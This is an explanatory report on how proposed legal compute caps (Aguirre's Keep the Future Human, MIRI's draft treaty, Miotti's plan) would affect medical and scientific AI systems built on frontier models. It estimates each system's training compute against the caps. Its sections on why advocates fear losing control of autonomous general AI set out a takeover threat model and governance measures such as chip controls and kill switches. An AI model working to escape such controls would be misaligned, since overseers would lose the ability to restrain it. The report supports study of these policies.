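# Scientific and medical AI systems built on frontier language models, and what compute caps would do to them

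## The systems, the caps and the question

Several of the best-known AI systems for science and medicine draw much of their ability from a general-purpose large language model. Google's Med-PaLM answers medical questions, and its AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses for biologists to test in the laboratory. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof, all from Google DeepMind, work on mathematics and algorithms. Each of these systems either runs on a model related to those behind ordinary chatbots or was made using one.

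Some people who fear that humans will lose control of AI want governments to impose a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI model. They want to keep AI in medicine and research, and they expect most of it to survive a cap. Whether they are right depends largely on how much of a specialised system's ability comes from the size of the general model it is built on.

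### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to turn input text into more text. Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The computer gives the network a stretch of text with the next piece hidden, compares the network's prediction with the real continuation, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pretraining consists of doing this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Predicting text well takes more than grammar, since a network that correctly continues a pharmacology textbook or a computer program must have learned some pharmacology or programming. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives this as the reason why training that looks so narrow produces a general model, one that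 handles many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers get it to do both through post-training. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a user can choose to use far more by having the model write long chains of reasoning, or by having it attempt a problem thousands of times and keeping the best attempt.

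The balance between these stages has shifted. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert survey for governments, described pretraining as compute-intensive and fine-tuning as labour-intensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from the same series, reported that recent gains in ability were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The effect of a legal limit on computation therefore depends heavily on which stages count towards the total.

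In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), "base model" means the raw product of pretraining. Engineers who build a specialised system usually start from a model that has also had post-training, so for judging caps it is more useful to define the base model as whichever general language model the specialised system is built on.

"Sitting on" a model can mean several things. A team can alter the base model's weights slightly so that it gives better medical answers. It can also leave the weights alone and build software around the model. *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, a survey of scientific agents by Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), describes the usual parts of such software: a planner that breaks a problem into tasks, a memory, a set of tools such as databases and simulators, and a verifier that checks results. The planner is generally a language model, but much of the rest can be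 ordinary code that needed no training. A training cap would therefore affect one component of the system, though often the one that supplies the ideas. Finally, a team can use a general model only during development, to prepare training material for a second model that does the job.

### Five systems and AlphaFold

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions in prose, including the kind that ordinary people type into a search engine. The researchers built it from Google's general model PaLM, using a light form of post-training that needs only a few worked examples.

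*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, which searches for short computer programs that solve problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. A language model with frozen weights writes candidate programs, and another program, the evaluator, automatically runs and scores each one. The best candidates go back into the model's prompt for the next round.

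*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) extends the same loop from single functions to entire codebases. Google has used the system on data-centre scheduling, chip design and open mathematical problems. It runs on two of Google's general Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more powerful one to produce better ideas.

AlphaProof looks for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained a network specifically to find these proofs, and a Gemini-based model translated its practice problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

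The AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini agents, each with its own role. They take a research goal in plain language, propose and criticise hypotheses, and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues designed the system so that a scientist can steer it throughout, and laboratory experiments then test its proposals (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025).

*Quo Vadis?*, a 2026 paper on AI and scientific discovery, groups the co-scientist with Sakana's AI Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin as agents that carry out extended research tasks, and treats these agents as especially significant for discovery. The question about caps therefore extends well beyond the five Google systems, though those five are convenient test cases.

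AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, is the comparison case for these systems. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of the protein chain. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained the version usually called AlphaFold 2 on structures that laboratories had already worked out, and gave the network the sequences of related proteins aligned with the target protein's sequence. They enlarged the training set with the network's own most confident predictions for proteins of unknown structure. They also built geometric rules into the design, such as the rule that the distances between any three parts of a protein must be able to form a triangle.

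One part of AlphaFold 2's training comes from language modelling. The network learned to fill in hidden pieces of protein sequences, much as earlier models had done with sentences. But the sequences are strings of amino acids, and the process involves no English. AlphaFold 2 does not depend on any general language model. It is a narrow model trained for one kind of task, and it cannot draft an experiment or explain a drug interaction.

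AlphaFold therefore supports the argument that AI can transform a science without ever-larger general models. But it is a poor guide to the other five systems, because how well AI can model proteins from protein data has little bearing on whether Med-PaLM would still give sound advice on a smaller base model, or whether the co-scientist would still propose anything interesting.

The border between narrow and general AI is less settled than this contrast suggests. According to the review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules as well as proteins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as general-purpose AI, on the ground that people can adapt such models to many tasks, whereas Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow. Aguirre's usage seems better for judging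 caps, because a model that covers many kinds of molecule still can't help with a contract or a piece of software. The term "language model" can also mislead, because a specialised system can be built on a large model that isn't general. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a review of tools for interpreting genetic variants, describes ESMFold, another structure predictor, as built on a language model trained on protein sequences.

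### Why limit AI to tools, and why through compute

Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His case for tools starts with how AI systems are trained. Because training sets the weights and nobody writes them by hand, nobody can tell from them what a system will do. This is tolerable in a narrow system, since a chess program may play a move that no one foresaw but will still only play chess. A general model can surprise its makers by doing entirely different kinds of things. Aguirre sees the gravest danger in a machine that combines high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality and high intelligence. Such a machine could replace people wholesale, and he thinks people could not expect to control it.

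Tool AI is AI that stays under meaningful human control because it lacks full autonomy, full generality or superhuman ability. It includes narrow systems with superhuman skill, general systems at about the human level, and combinations of the two in which people keep the important decisions. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre claims that by stopping at Tool AI "we may lose surprisingly little". His two main reasons are that people have barely begun to use existing general models, and that some of the most capable systems, including ones for scientific prediction, are narrow and need far less computation than the largest general models. On this view, medicine needs powerful tools for researchers more than it needs artificial researchers. He grants that some cures would come later, and calls this "a real cost".

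Both grounds are reasonable, but neither quite covers the systems described above. The point about narrow systems applies to systems like AlphaFold. The point about unused potential holds for existing models that people can legally keep running, but it leaves open how much better the next generation would have been.

A legal limit needs a quantity that inspectors can measure, and there is no agreed measure of autonomy or generality. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that sets out the proposed limits, Aguirre argues that computation meets this need. Auditors can check a developer's total once there are clear rules for counting it. Computation also depends on physical hardware. Anyone can copy software across a border at almost no cost, but the specialised chips that train large models are expensive and very hard to make, and only a handful of companies are in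 the supply chain. Aguirre compares the chips to enriched uranium, except that manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could report its location, refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, or stop after a licensed amount of work.

He acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms can achieve the same capability with less compute, so a limit may have to come down over time or may stop mattering. Cheaper hardware makes any fixed limit harder to enforce.

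This proxy is awkward for science and medicine because a training cap applies before anyone knows what the model will be used for. The same training run can produce the model behind a chatbot, a programming agent that works for hours unsupervised, and a tool that suggests drug targets to a liver specialist. The AI co-scientist, with a researcher steering it and a laboratory checking its results, looks very much like Tool AI, and Aguirre gives AI-powered research tools as an example of that category. But it is built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its date, and caps are meant to restrain frontier models. Whether a particular cap would apply to a particular model depends on where the limit is set and what counts toward it, and the proposals differ on both.

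### A test in four steps

A reader can put the same four questions to any of these systems, or to one that appears next year.

1. Is its base model above the cap? AlphaFold 2 drops out here, since it has no general model underneath (a cap that covered narrow models too would call for a separate check). AlphaProof needs the question twice, once for the network that finds the proofs and once for the general model that translated the practice problems. A system may also pass while its planned successor fails.

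2. If so, would a smaller model do the same job? The best evidence comes from putting a smaller model into the same system, leaving everything else alone, and measuring the difference. A design that merely accepts other models settles less than it seems to. Gottweis and colleagues call the co-scientist's architecture model-agnostic, and in the same sentence expect it to gain from stronger models, which suggests that a weaker one would cost something. "The same job" also needs pinning down, because passing a medical exam and advising a worried patient are different jobs.

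3. If not, can the ability be kept through distillation, a model already trained or a licensed exception? Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It needs a teacher, so somebody must have trained a large model at some point, before the cap or with permission. An existing model stays useful only while the law lets people run it and its knowledge has not gone too stale. A licensed exception, or carve-out, lets a named purpose such as medical technology exceed the limit, but it also brings back a large general model, with whatever dangers led people to want the cap.

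4. What is lost if none of these works? The fair comparison is with the next best thing available, which might be a smaller general model, a narrow one in the style of AlphaFold, or researchers and doctors working without AI. A delay is a smaller loss than a discovery that never comes, although for a patient who is ill now there may be little between them. Part of the loss would also fall on systems that nobody has built yet, and the record of the existing ones gives only indirect evidence about those.

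## What the proposed caps limit and how they count

Whether a base model exceeds the cap depends on the proposal. The caps in the two most detailed proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, and the proposals also differ in what they count toward the total.

Both count in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the number of these steps it took to produce it. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 1e24 FLOP means a one followed by 24 zeros. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a running model.

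Governments already have rules with compute thresholds, but these impose obligations on developers who cross them and let them continue, whereas a cap makes them stop. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two examples of such thresholds. The EU AI Act puts requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used 1e26 FLOP to identify "controlled models".

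### The numbers

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 1e27 FLOP on the total compute going into any output of an AI model, and a second limit of 1e20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs. Developers would have to report anything above 1e25 FLOP or 1e18 FLOP/s. No trained system had reached 1e27 FLOP when he published in 2025, so that limit would not have ruled out any existing system. An international agency could later lower the 1e27 limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable safety.

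The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, proposes much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training runs above 1e23 FLOP. Runs within those caps need permission if they exceed 1e22 FLOP, and smaller runs don't. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps all three figures.

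To get permission, the developer has to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an official whitelist. The treaty's technical body can also inspect the training data. Scher and colleagues expect that data to include personal health information, which inspectors could view but not copy or disclose. A group of hospitals training a mid-sized model on patient records would have to accept these conditions.

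The draft also regulates chips. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s must sit in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip that performs about 1e15 operations per second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university lab might own. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach 1e24. A lab with a larger cluster could keep using its chips, but it might have to move them into a larger data centre and log in remotely, as many labs already do with rented machines.

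The drafters set the limit this low because nobody can say before training what a model will be able to do, and because they want a margin for algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Their ban starts a little below the near-frontier open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3e24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The drafters accept that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so the cap would stop developers from training new models of a size that the drafters themselves thought safe.

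Two older plans are similar. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023), working with Akash Wasil, proposed a moratorium above 1e24 FLOP and regulation from 1e21, with a yearly review that he expected to lower the limits. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own plan because it would send all frontier development through one international body. He endorses it but thinks it needs more political will. Under such a plan, a medical or scientific team that wanted a frontier base model would depend on what that body chose to build and share.

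The thousandfold gap between Aguirre's limit and MIRI's matters because many models fall within it. A base model trained with 5e25 FLOP is 20 times below Aguirre's limit and 50 times above MIRI's. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 1e25 FLOP by then, starting with GPT-4. A developer who trained a new model for medicine with as much compute as GPT-4 would have to file a report under Aguirre's proposal and would be breaking the law under MIRI's.

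### What goes into the total

Aguirre's counting rule is more ambitious. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a "compute causal graph" for each output, which includes every earlier computation that could have changed the output if it had come out differently. These include running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model wrote some of that data, the second model's computations count as well, and so on backwards. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, the accountant assumes that a computation did matter.

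A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's training compute. Failed attempts are exempt, so if a developer trains several models and a person discards some, the compute used to train the discarded models doesn't count towards the total for the one that is kept.

It is less clear how to count discarded candidates when a program discards them. In FunSearch the evaluator does this, and its scores affect what the language model sees next, so on a plain reading the whole search belongs to the graph of the final answer. Counting the whole search would rarely matter, because a thousand H100s running at full capacity for a month perform about 2.6e24 operations, roughly 0.25% of Aguirre's limit.

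The proposal is inconsistent about whether the 1e27 FLOP limit includes running a model, which could matter for a system that works on one problem for a very long time. The chapter that sets out the caps applies the limit to everything behind an output, including running the model, but the worked example in the appendix applies it only to training. A system running at the full permitted speed of 1e20 FLOP/s would use 1e27 FLOP in about 116 days, not counting its training. The stricter reading would also require a sharper definition of the human cut-off. A biologist who edits the AI co-scientist's hypotheses and feeds them back in has changed the input, but the rule doesn't specify how much editing is "significant".

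MIRI's draft counts training runs instead of using a causal graph. Article II defines a run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so prompting a finished model or building software around it doesn't add to the total. The proposals also use different units. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit equivalents or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Aguirre leaves such details to a standards body. These differences might change a total by a small factor, which is minor next to a thousandfold gap.

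### Fine-tuning a large model

Aguirre's scheme counts the original training again when somebody adapts an existing model, which matters a great deal for specialised systems. The total for a fine-tuned model is the original model's compute plus the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the new data.

The MIRI draft counts post-training separately from pre-training. Article II defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training" and gives it its own limit of 1e23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement also counts as post-training. The commentary confirms that this is intentional. Many of these older models were trained with well over 1e24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them, so the drafters think it hopeless to forbid their use and try only to prevent large modifications.

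Suppose a team takes a base model trained with 2e25 FLOP and fine-tunes it on medical text with another 1e21. Aguirre's proposal counts both, for a total barely above 2e25, so the team files a report and continues. Under the MIRI draft, if the base model existed before the agreement, only the 1e21 FLOP of fine-tuning counts and the team needs no permission. If the base model didn't exist by then, its developer could not lawfully have trained it without a special exception, so the team would have nothing to fine-tune.

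The article leaves open whether the compute from several post-training runs on the same model counts together toward the limit. A developer could perhaps keep each run under 1e23 FLOP and still go well past that in total. The inspectors could refuse any run above 1e22 FLOP, but they would have no authority over smaller ones.

Miotti's draft sets the same 1e24 FLOP threshold as MIRI's, but its effect is much harsher. It bans possessing and using systems above that threshold as well as developing them, so existing base models above it would also be banned. Aguirre's limit also applies to use, but it is so high that no model of early 2025 would have exceeded it.

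| | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban starts above | 1e27 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP (1e23 for post-training) | 1e24 FLOP |
| Oversight starts above | 1e25 FLOP or 1e18 FLOP/s | 1e22 FLOP | 1e21 FLOP |
| Limit on running speed | 1e20 FLOP/s | no fixed figure | none |
| Original training counts again in a fine-tuned model | yes | no | not spelled out |
| Use of existing models above the limit | banned | allowed | banned |

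### The limit on running speed

An H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second, so reaching Aguirre's limit of 1e20 FLOP/s takes roughly 100,000 of them. In his notes, he estimates that 1e18 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 H100s, or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which cost about $5 million. The limit is 100 times higher, equivalent to about 10,000 B200s costing $500 million.

A research system is unlikely to come near this limit. A language model performs about two operations per active weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. If a thousand copies of a very large model, with a trillion active weights, worked on a single scientific problem at once and each wrote 100 tokens a second, they would use 2e17 FLOP/s, which is 500 times below the limit. Even if the chips used only a tenth of their capacity, the cluster would still be 50 times below the limit, though large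 enough to report.

The proposed speed limit applies to the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time taken to produce it, but the appendix approximates this rate by the speed of the whole cluster doing the work. Under that approximation, a company that serves millions of unrelated users from one huge data centre could exceed the limit even if every individual job were tiny. A sensible standard would use the definition instead.

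The MIRI draft lets the technical body restrict how fast chips compute or communicate, so that inspectors can tell permitted use of a model from forbidden training, but it sets no fixed limit on how fast a model may run. Any chips the inspectors can't verify must stay off, so scientific use of the older models would depend on the inspections working.

### Rules that depend on what a model can do

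Below his limits, Aguirre would regulate by capability. Keep the Future Human defines three properties that a model can have in a strong form:

- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so.
- Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks that nobody specifically trained the model for, and a real ability to learn new ones.
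- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

The tier depends on how many of these a system has. With none, it faces no requirements. With one, it needs no permission for training, and the rules for its release depend on the risk. AlphaFold (intelligence only) and GPT-4 (generality only) are in this tier. With two, the developer must register the training run and, before release, pass independent audits and present a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. With all three, the developer needs approval before training starts, and the release conditions include a kill switch that nobody can remove. Any system over either compute limit is banned.

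A system like the AI co-scientist would probably have at least two of the properties, since its base model is general and performs at expert level on many tasks. Whether it has the third, autonomy, is debatable. A scientist steers it, but the definition includes systems that someone could easily make work alone, and that may well be true of a set of agents that already plan, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system could therefore fall in the strictest tier short of a ban, even though it looks like a tool in normal use. Aguirre would also put some narrow biology systems in a higher tier than their number of properties suggests. He thinks an expert virology system, for example, deserves more scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive.

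The proposed liability rules would also push developers to keep systems small. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. They could avoid this liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that its compute stays under a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

### Limits on research

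The MIRI draft restricts research as well as compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a run of 1e24 FLOP would achieve what takes 1e27 today, and the ban would have done little more than delay that ability. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. The technical body would decide which of these projects to monitor and which to ban.

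The article explicitly permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery and materials science, as long as it does not advance general abilities. This line is easy to draw for AlphaFold but harder for AlphaEvolve, which works on both open mathematical problems and chip design. A mathematician could presumably keep using AlphaEvolve, while an engineer who used it to design the next AI chip would be doing restricted research.

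Whether smaller models could take over from large ones depends partly on which cap applies. Aguirre expects companies to respond to his cap by making small models better and more specialised. He imagines a developer using half the permitted compute for general pretraining and half for one narrow field, which might give superhuman skill in that field on top of near-human general ability. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could still specialise a model, with far less compute, but the general improvements in training that have made small models stronger every year would largely stop, which is the purpose of Article VIII. Evidence that small models are catching up is therefore more relevant under Aguirre's cap than under MIRI's.

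### What the authors promise

Aguirre promises the most, writing in Keep the Future Human that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". To show how much potential remains in existing models, he quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if no larger ones followed. Aguirre would accept slower cures because he thinks waiting would do much less harm than rushing, since almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of a safe system built later and nobody could undo a disaster.

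That argument is strong if the danger is as great as he believes, but it is weakest for people who are already seriously ill, because many of them fall outside "almost everyone". Elsewhere in the chapter, he also gives a reason to doubt the optimism about narrow tools. He notes that driving is nominally a narrow task and that fairly small systems do it fairly reliably, but that doing it safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. Much of medicine may also require that kind of knowledge.

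Scher and colleagues promise less. In their abstract, they speak of preserving access to "current, safe AI applications", which leaves out much that might otherwise be developed during the halt they want, and that halt might last for decades. Their draft allows exceptions for medical technology, but the first cost they list for the agreement is that it "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

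## Estimating the training compute behind each system

Whether a base model exceeds a cap depends on how much compute went into it, which developers haven't disclosed for most of the models here. Outsiders can estimate it, sometimes to within a few tens of percent, but other estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Because the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, even a poor estimate can be enough to show that a model falls between them.

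### Counting operations

The most reliable method needs two numbers: how many parameters a model has (in practice, its weights) and how many tokens its developer trained it on. For every token, the computer first runs the text forward through the network to get a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or four operations. So:

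training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PaLM, the base model for Med-PaLM, has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2.5e24 FLOP. Med-PaLM's post-training added very little to that total. PaLM's training compute is about 2.5 times MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP and about 1/400 of Aguirre's limit of 1e27 FLOP.

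*Compute-intensive models*, a table from the database of the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the formula's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B with the figure published by its developer, Meta. For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the same as Meta's figure.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Compute estimates for these models should include only the active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives an estimate of 3.3e24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6e25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

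### Counting chips

The second method uses details of the hardware, which may be public even when the number of parameters or tokens is secret. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the training run achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50%.

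The guide uses ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image model, as an example. OpenAI disclosed that training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 1.25e14 operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch prefers the first method whenever it has the inputs, because the second nearly always requires guessing the utilisation.

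### Inferring compute from test scores

For some models neither method works, so Epoch estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested how well test scores predict training compute by hiding the compute of models for which it knew the figure. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimates the compute of efficiently trained models. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6e24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0e24. DeepSeek-V2 is right at MIRI's limit, so an inspector who relied on test scores would have wrongly accused its developer of using almost five times the limit.

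Epoch labels its database entries by confidence. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is 31. PaLM belongs with the confident estimates, and the real error is probably far below threefold because both inputs to its estimate are public. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports about the hardware, with a 90% range from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25. GPT-4 is usually named as the first model above 1e25 FLOP, but it might have been slightly below that.

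### PaLM 2: Med-PaLM 2 and FunSearch

Med-PaLM 2, which followed Med-PaLM in 2023, uses PaLM 2. Google's technical report on PaLM 2 does not give the parameter or token counts, but it says the largest version is smaller than PaLM and took more compute to train, which puts it above PaLM's 2.5e24 FLOP. CNBC reported in May 2023, from internal documents, that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. If those figures are right, the formula gives 7.3e24 FLOP, about three times PaLM's total. This is close enough to 1e25 that a modest error in the leaked figures could put the true total above that level.

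FunSearch mainly used Codey, a PaLM 2 model that Google had fine-tuned on computer code. PaLM 2 models come in several sizes, and Codey's isn't public. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve paper describes FunSearch's models as small. If Google trained every PaLM 2 model on the 3.6 trillion tokens that CNBC reported, a model would need about 46 billion parameters to pass 1e24 FLOP. Codey could have used more or less compute than that, but it is very unlikely to have used more than 1e25 FLOP, since even the largest PaLM 2 model probably didn't.

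### Gemini 2.0: AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist

AlphaEvolve combined Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Pro when its developers described it in May 2025. The AI co-scientist was also first built on Gemini 2.0. Google has not disclosed how many parameters these models have or how many tokens they were trained on.

Epoch estimates that two of their predecessors, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, used 5.0e25 and 1.6e25 FLOP respectively. The first estimate is based partly on guesses about the hardware, and the second on test scores alone. The later model seems to have used less compute, so a higher version number doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run.

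Epoch gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because it had fitted its curve to older models and improvements in training methods since then would have made the estimate too high. It still thinks the model probably took more than 1e25 FLOP, because it performs at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of hardware. No public information rules out a run of about 3e26 FLOP, which is what 100,000 of the chips Google introduced in 2024 would perform in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The best evidence for an upper bound is Aguirre's statement that no system had reached 1e27 FLOP when he published in 2025.

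Flash is the smaller and faster of the two, and Epoch doesn't include it among the models above 1e25 FLOP. If Google trained it on as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1, Flash would exceed the 1e24 cap with only 11 billion active parameters and the 1e25 cap with 107 billion. It seems very likely that a model of its quality exceeds the lower cap, but it may or may not exceed the higher one.

### AlphaProof

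AlphaProof needs two entries, one for its own network and one for the Gemini model.

The network is small. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey of the field, reports 3 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of pretraining data, so each pass through the data would take 5.4e21 FLOP. Even fifty passes would take only 2.7e23 FLOP. Most of the compute went into reinforcement learning, where the network attempted millions of problems and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, a paper about a prover that used much less compute, put this stage at 80,000 TPU-days. A TPU-day is one TPU, Google's own AI chip, running for a day.

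Converting the 80,000 TPU-days into FLOP requires guessing which chip Google used. Its TPUs of the period had peak speeds between about 2e14 and 9e14 operations per second. At 30 to 50% utilisation, the reinforcement learning took between about 4e23 and 3e24 FLOP, a range that includes MIRI's limit for new models. But MIRI's draft would count this stage as post-training, which has a limit of 1e23, below the whole range. AlphaProof would have stayed under that limit only if Google used its slowest chips and they averaged less than about 7% of their peak speed. That is possible, since chips may sit idle while Lean checks a step, but it seems unlikely for a run this large. AlphaProof, a narrow system with a tiny network, would therefore probably have been illegal to train without an exception.

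Using AlphaProof on a hard theorem might need the inspectors' approval too. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training on variations of the problem it is trying to solve. Kripner and Straka give a figure of 500 TPU-days for each such problem, or roughly 3e21 to 2e22 FLOP. The MIRI draft would treat this as a training run, and the upper estimate exceeds the 1e22 FLOP threshold at which a run needs approval.

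Google DeepMind (2024) said that a fine-tuned version of Gemini translated AlphaProof's practice problems into formal statements, and that people translated the contest problems by hand. Translating the practice problems produced about 80 million formal statements and took another 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning did, or less than two minutes of one chip's time per statement. Training Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's main large model in mid-2024, took about 1.6e25 FLOP. If the translator was built on that model, Aguirre's rule would add up the Gemini training, the translation and the reinforcement learning, for a total of around 2e25 FLOP, nearly all of it from training Gemini. The developer would have to report that total but could go ahead.

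### Two narrow biology models

Aguirre argues that narrow scientific systems need far less compute than the largest general models, and this is true of every biology model whose total training compute is known. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 1e25 FLOP and found none. But a system can use far less compute than the largest general models and still exceed what MIRI would allow.

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on protein sequences, structures and functions, and the model can propose new proteins. It has 98 billion parameters, and its developers reported using 1.07e24 FLOP to train it, 7% above MIRI's limit. A team led by the Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. The formula gives 2.2e24 FLOP for Evo 2, nearly as much as PaLM. Neither model can advise a patient or write a contract, but a cap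 of 1e24 FLOP with no exception for narrow models would stop anyone from training another like them.

ESM3 also shows how easy it is to get the token count wrong. Its developers describe a dataset of 771 billion unique tokens, but the network saw much of the data more than once, and each repetition takes as much compute as the first pass. Using 771 billion in the formula gives 4.5e23 FLOP, an underestimate that would put the model well under MIRI's limit.

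### The systems against the caps

The table compares these estimates with MIRI's limit (1e24), Aguirre's (1e27) and the two levels in between. "Probably" marks a judgment based on indirect evidence.

| System | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 1e24 | 1e25 | 1e26 | 1e27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM | PaLM | 2.5e24 | above | below | below | below |
| Med-PaLM 2 | PaLM 2, largest size | about 7e24, from press figures | above | unknown | below | below |
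| FunSearch | Codey | undisclosed | unknown | probably below | below | below |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Pro | undisclosed | above | probably above | unknown | below |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash | undisclosed | probably above | unknown | probably below | below |
| AI co-scientist | Gemini 2.0 | undisclosed | probably above | unknown | unknown | below |
| AlphaProof | its own network | 4e23 to 3e24 | unknown | below | below | below |
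| AlphaProof | Gemini, for translation | undisclosed | probably above | unknown | probably below | below |
| ESM3 | itself | 1.07e24 | above | below | below | below |
| Evo 2 | itself | 2.2e24 | above | below | below | below |

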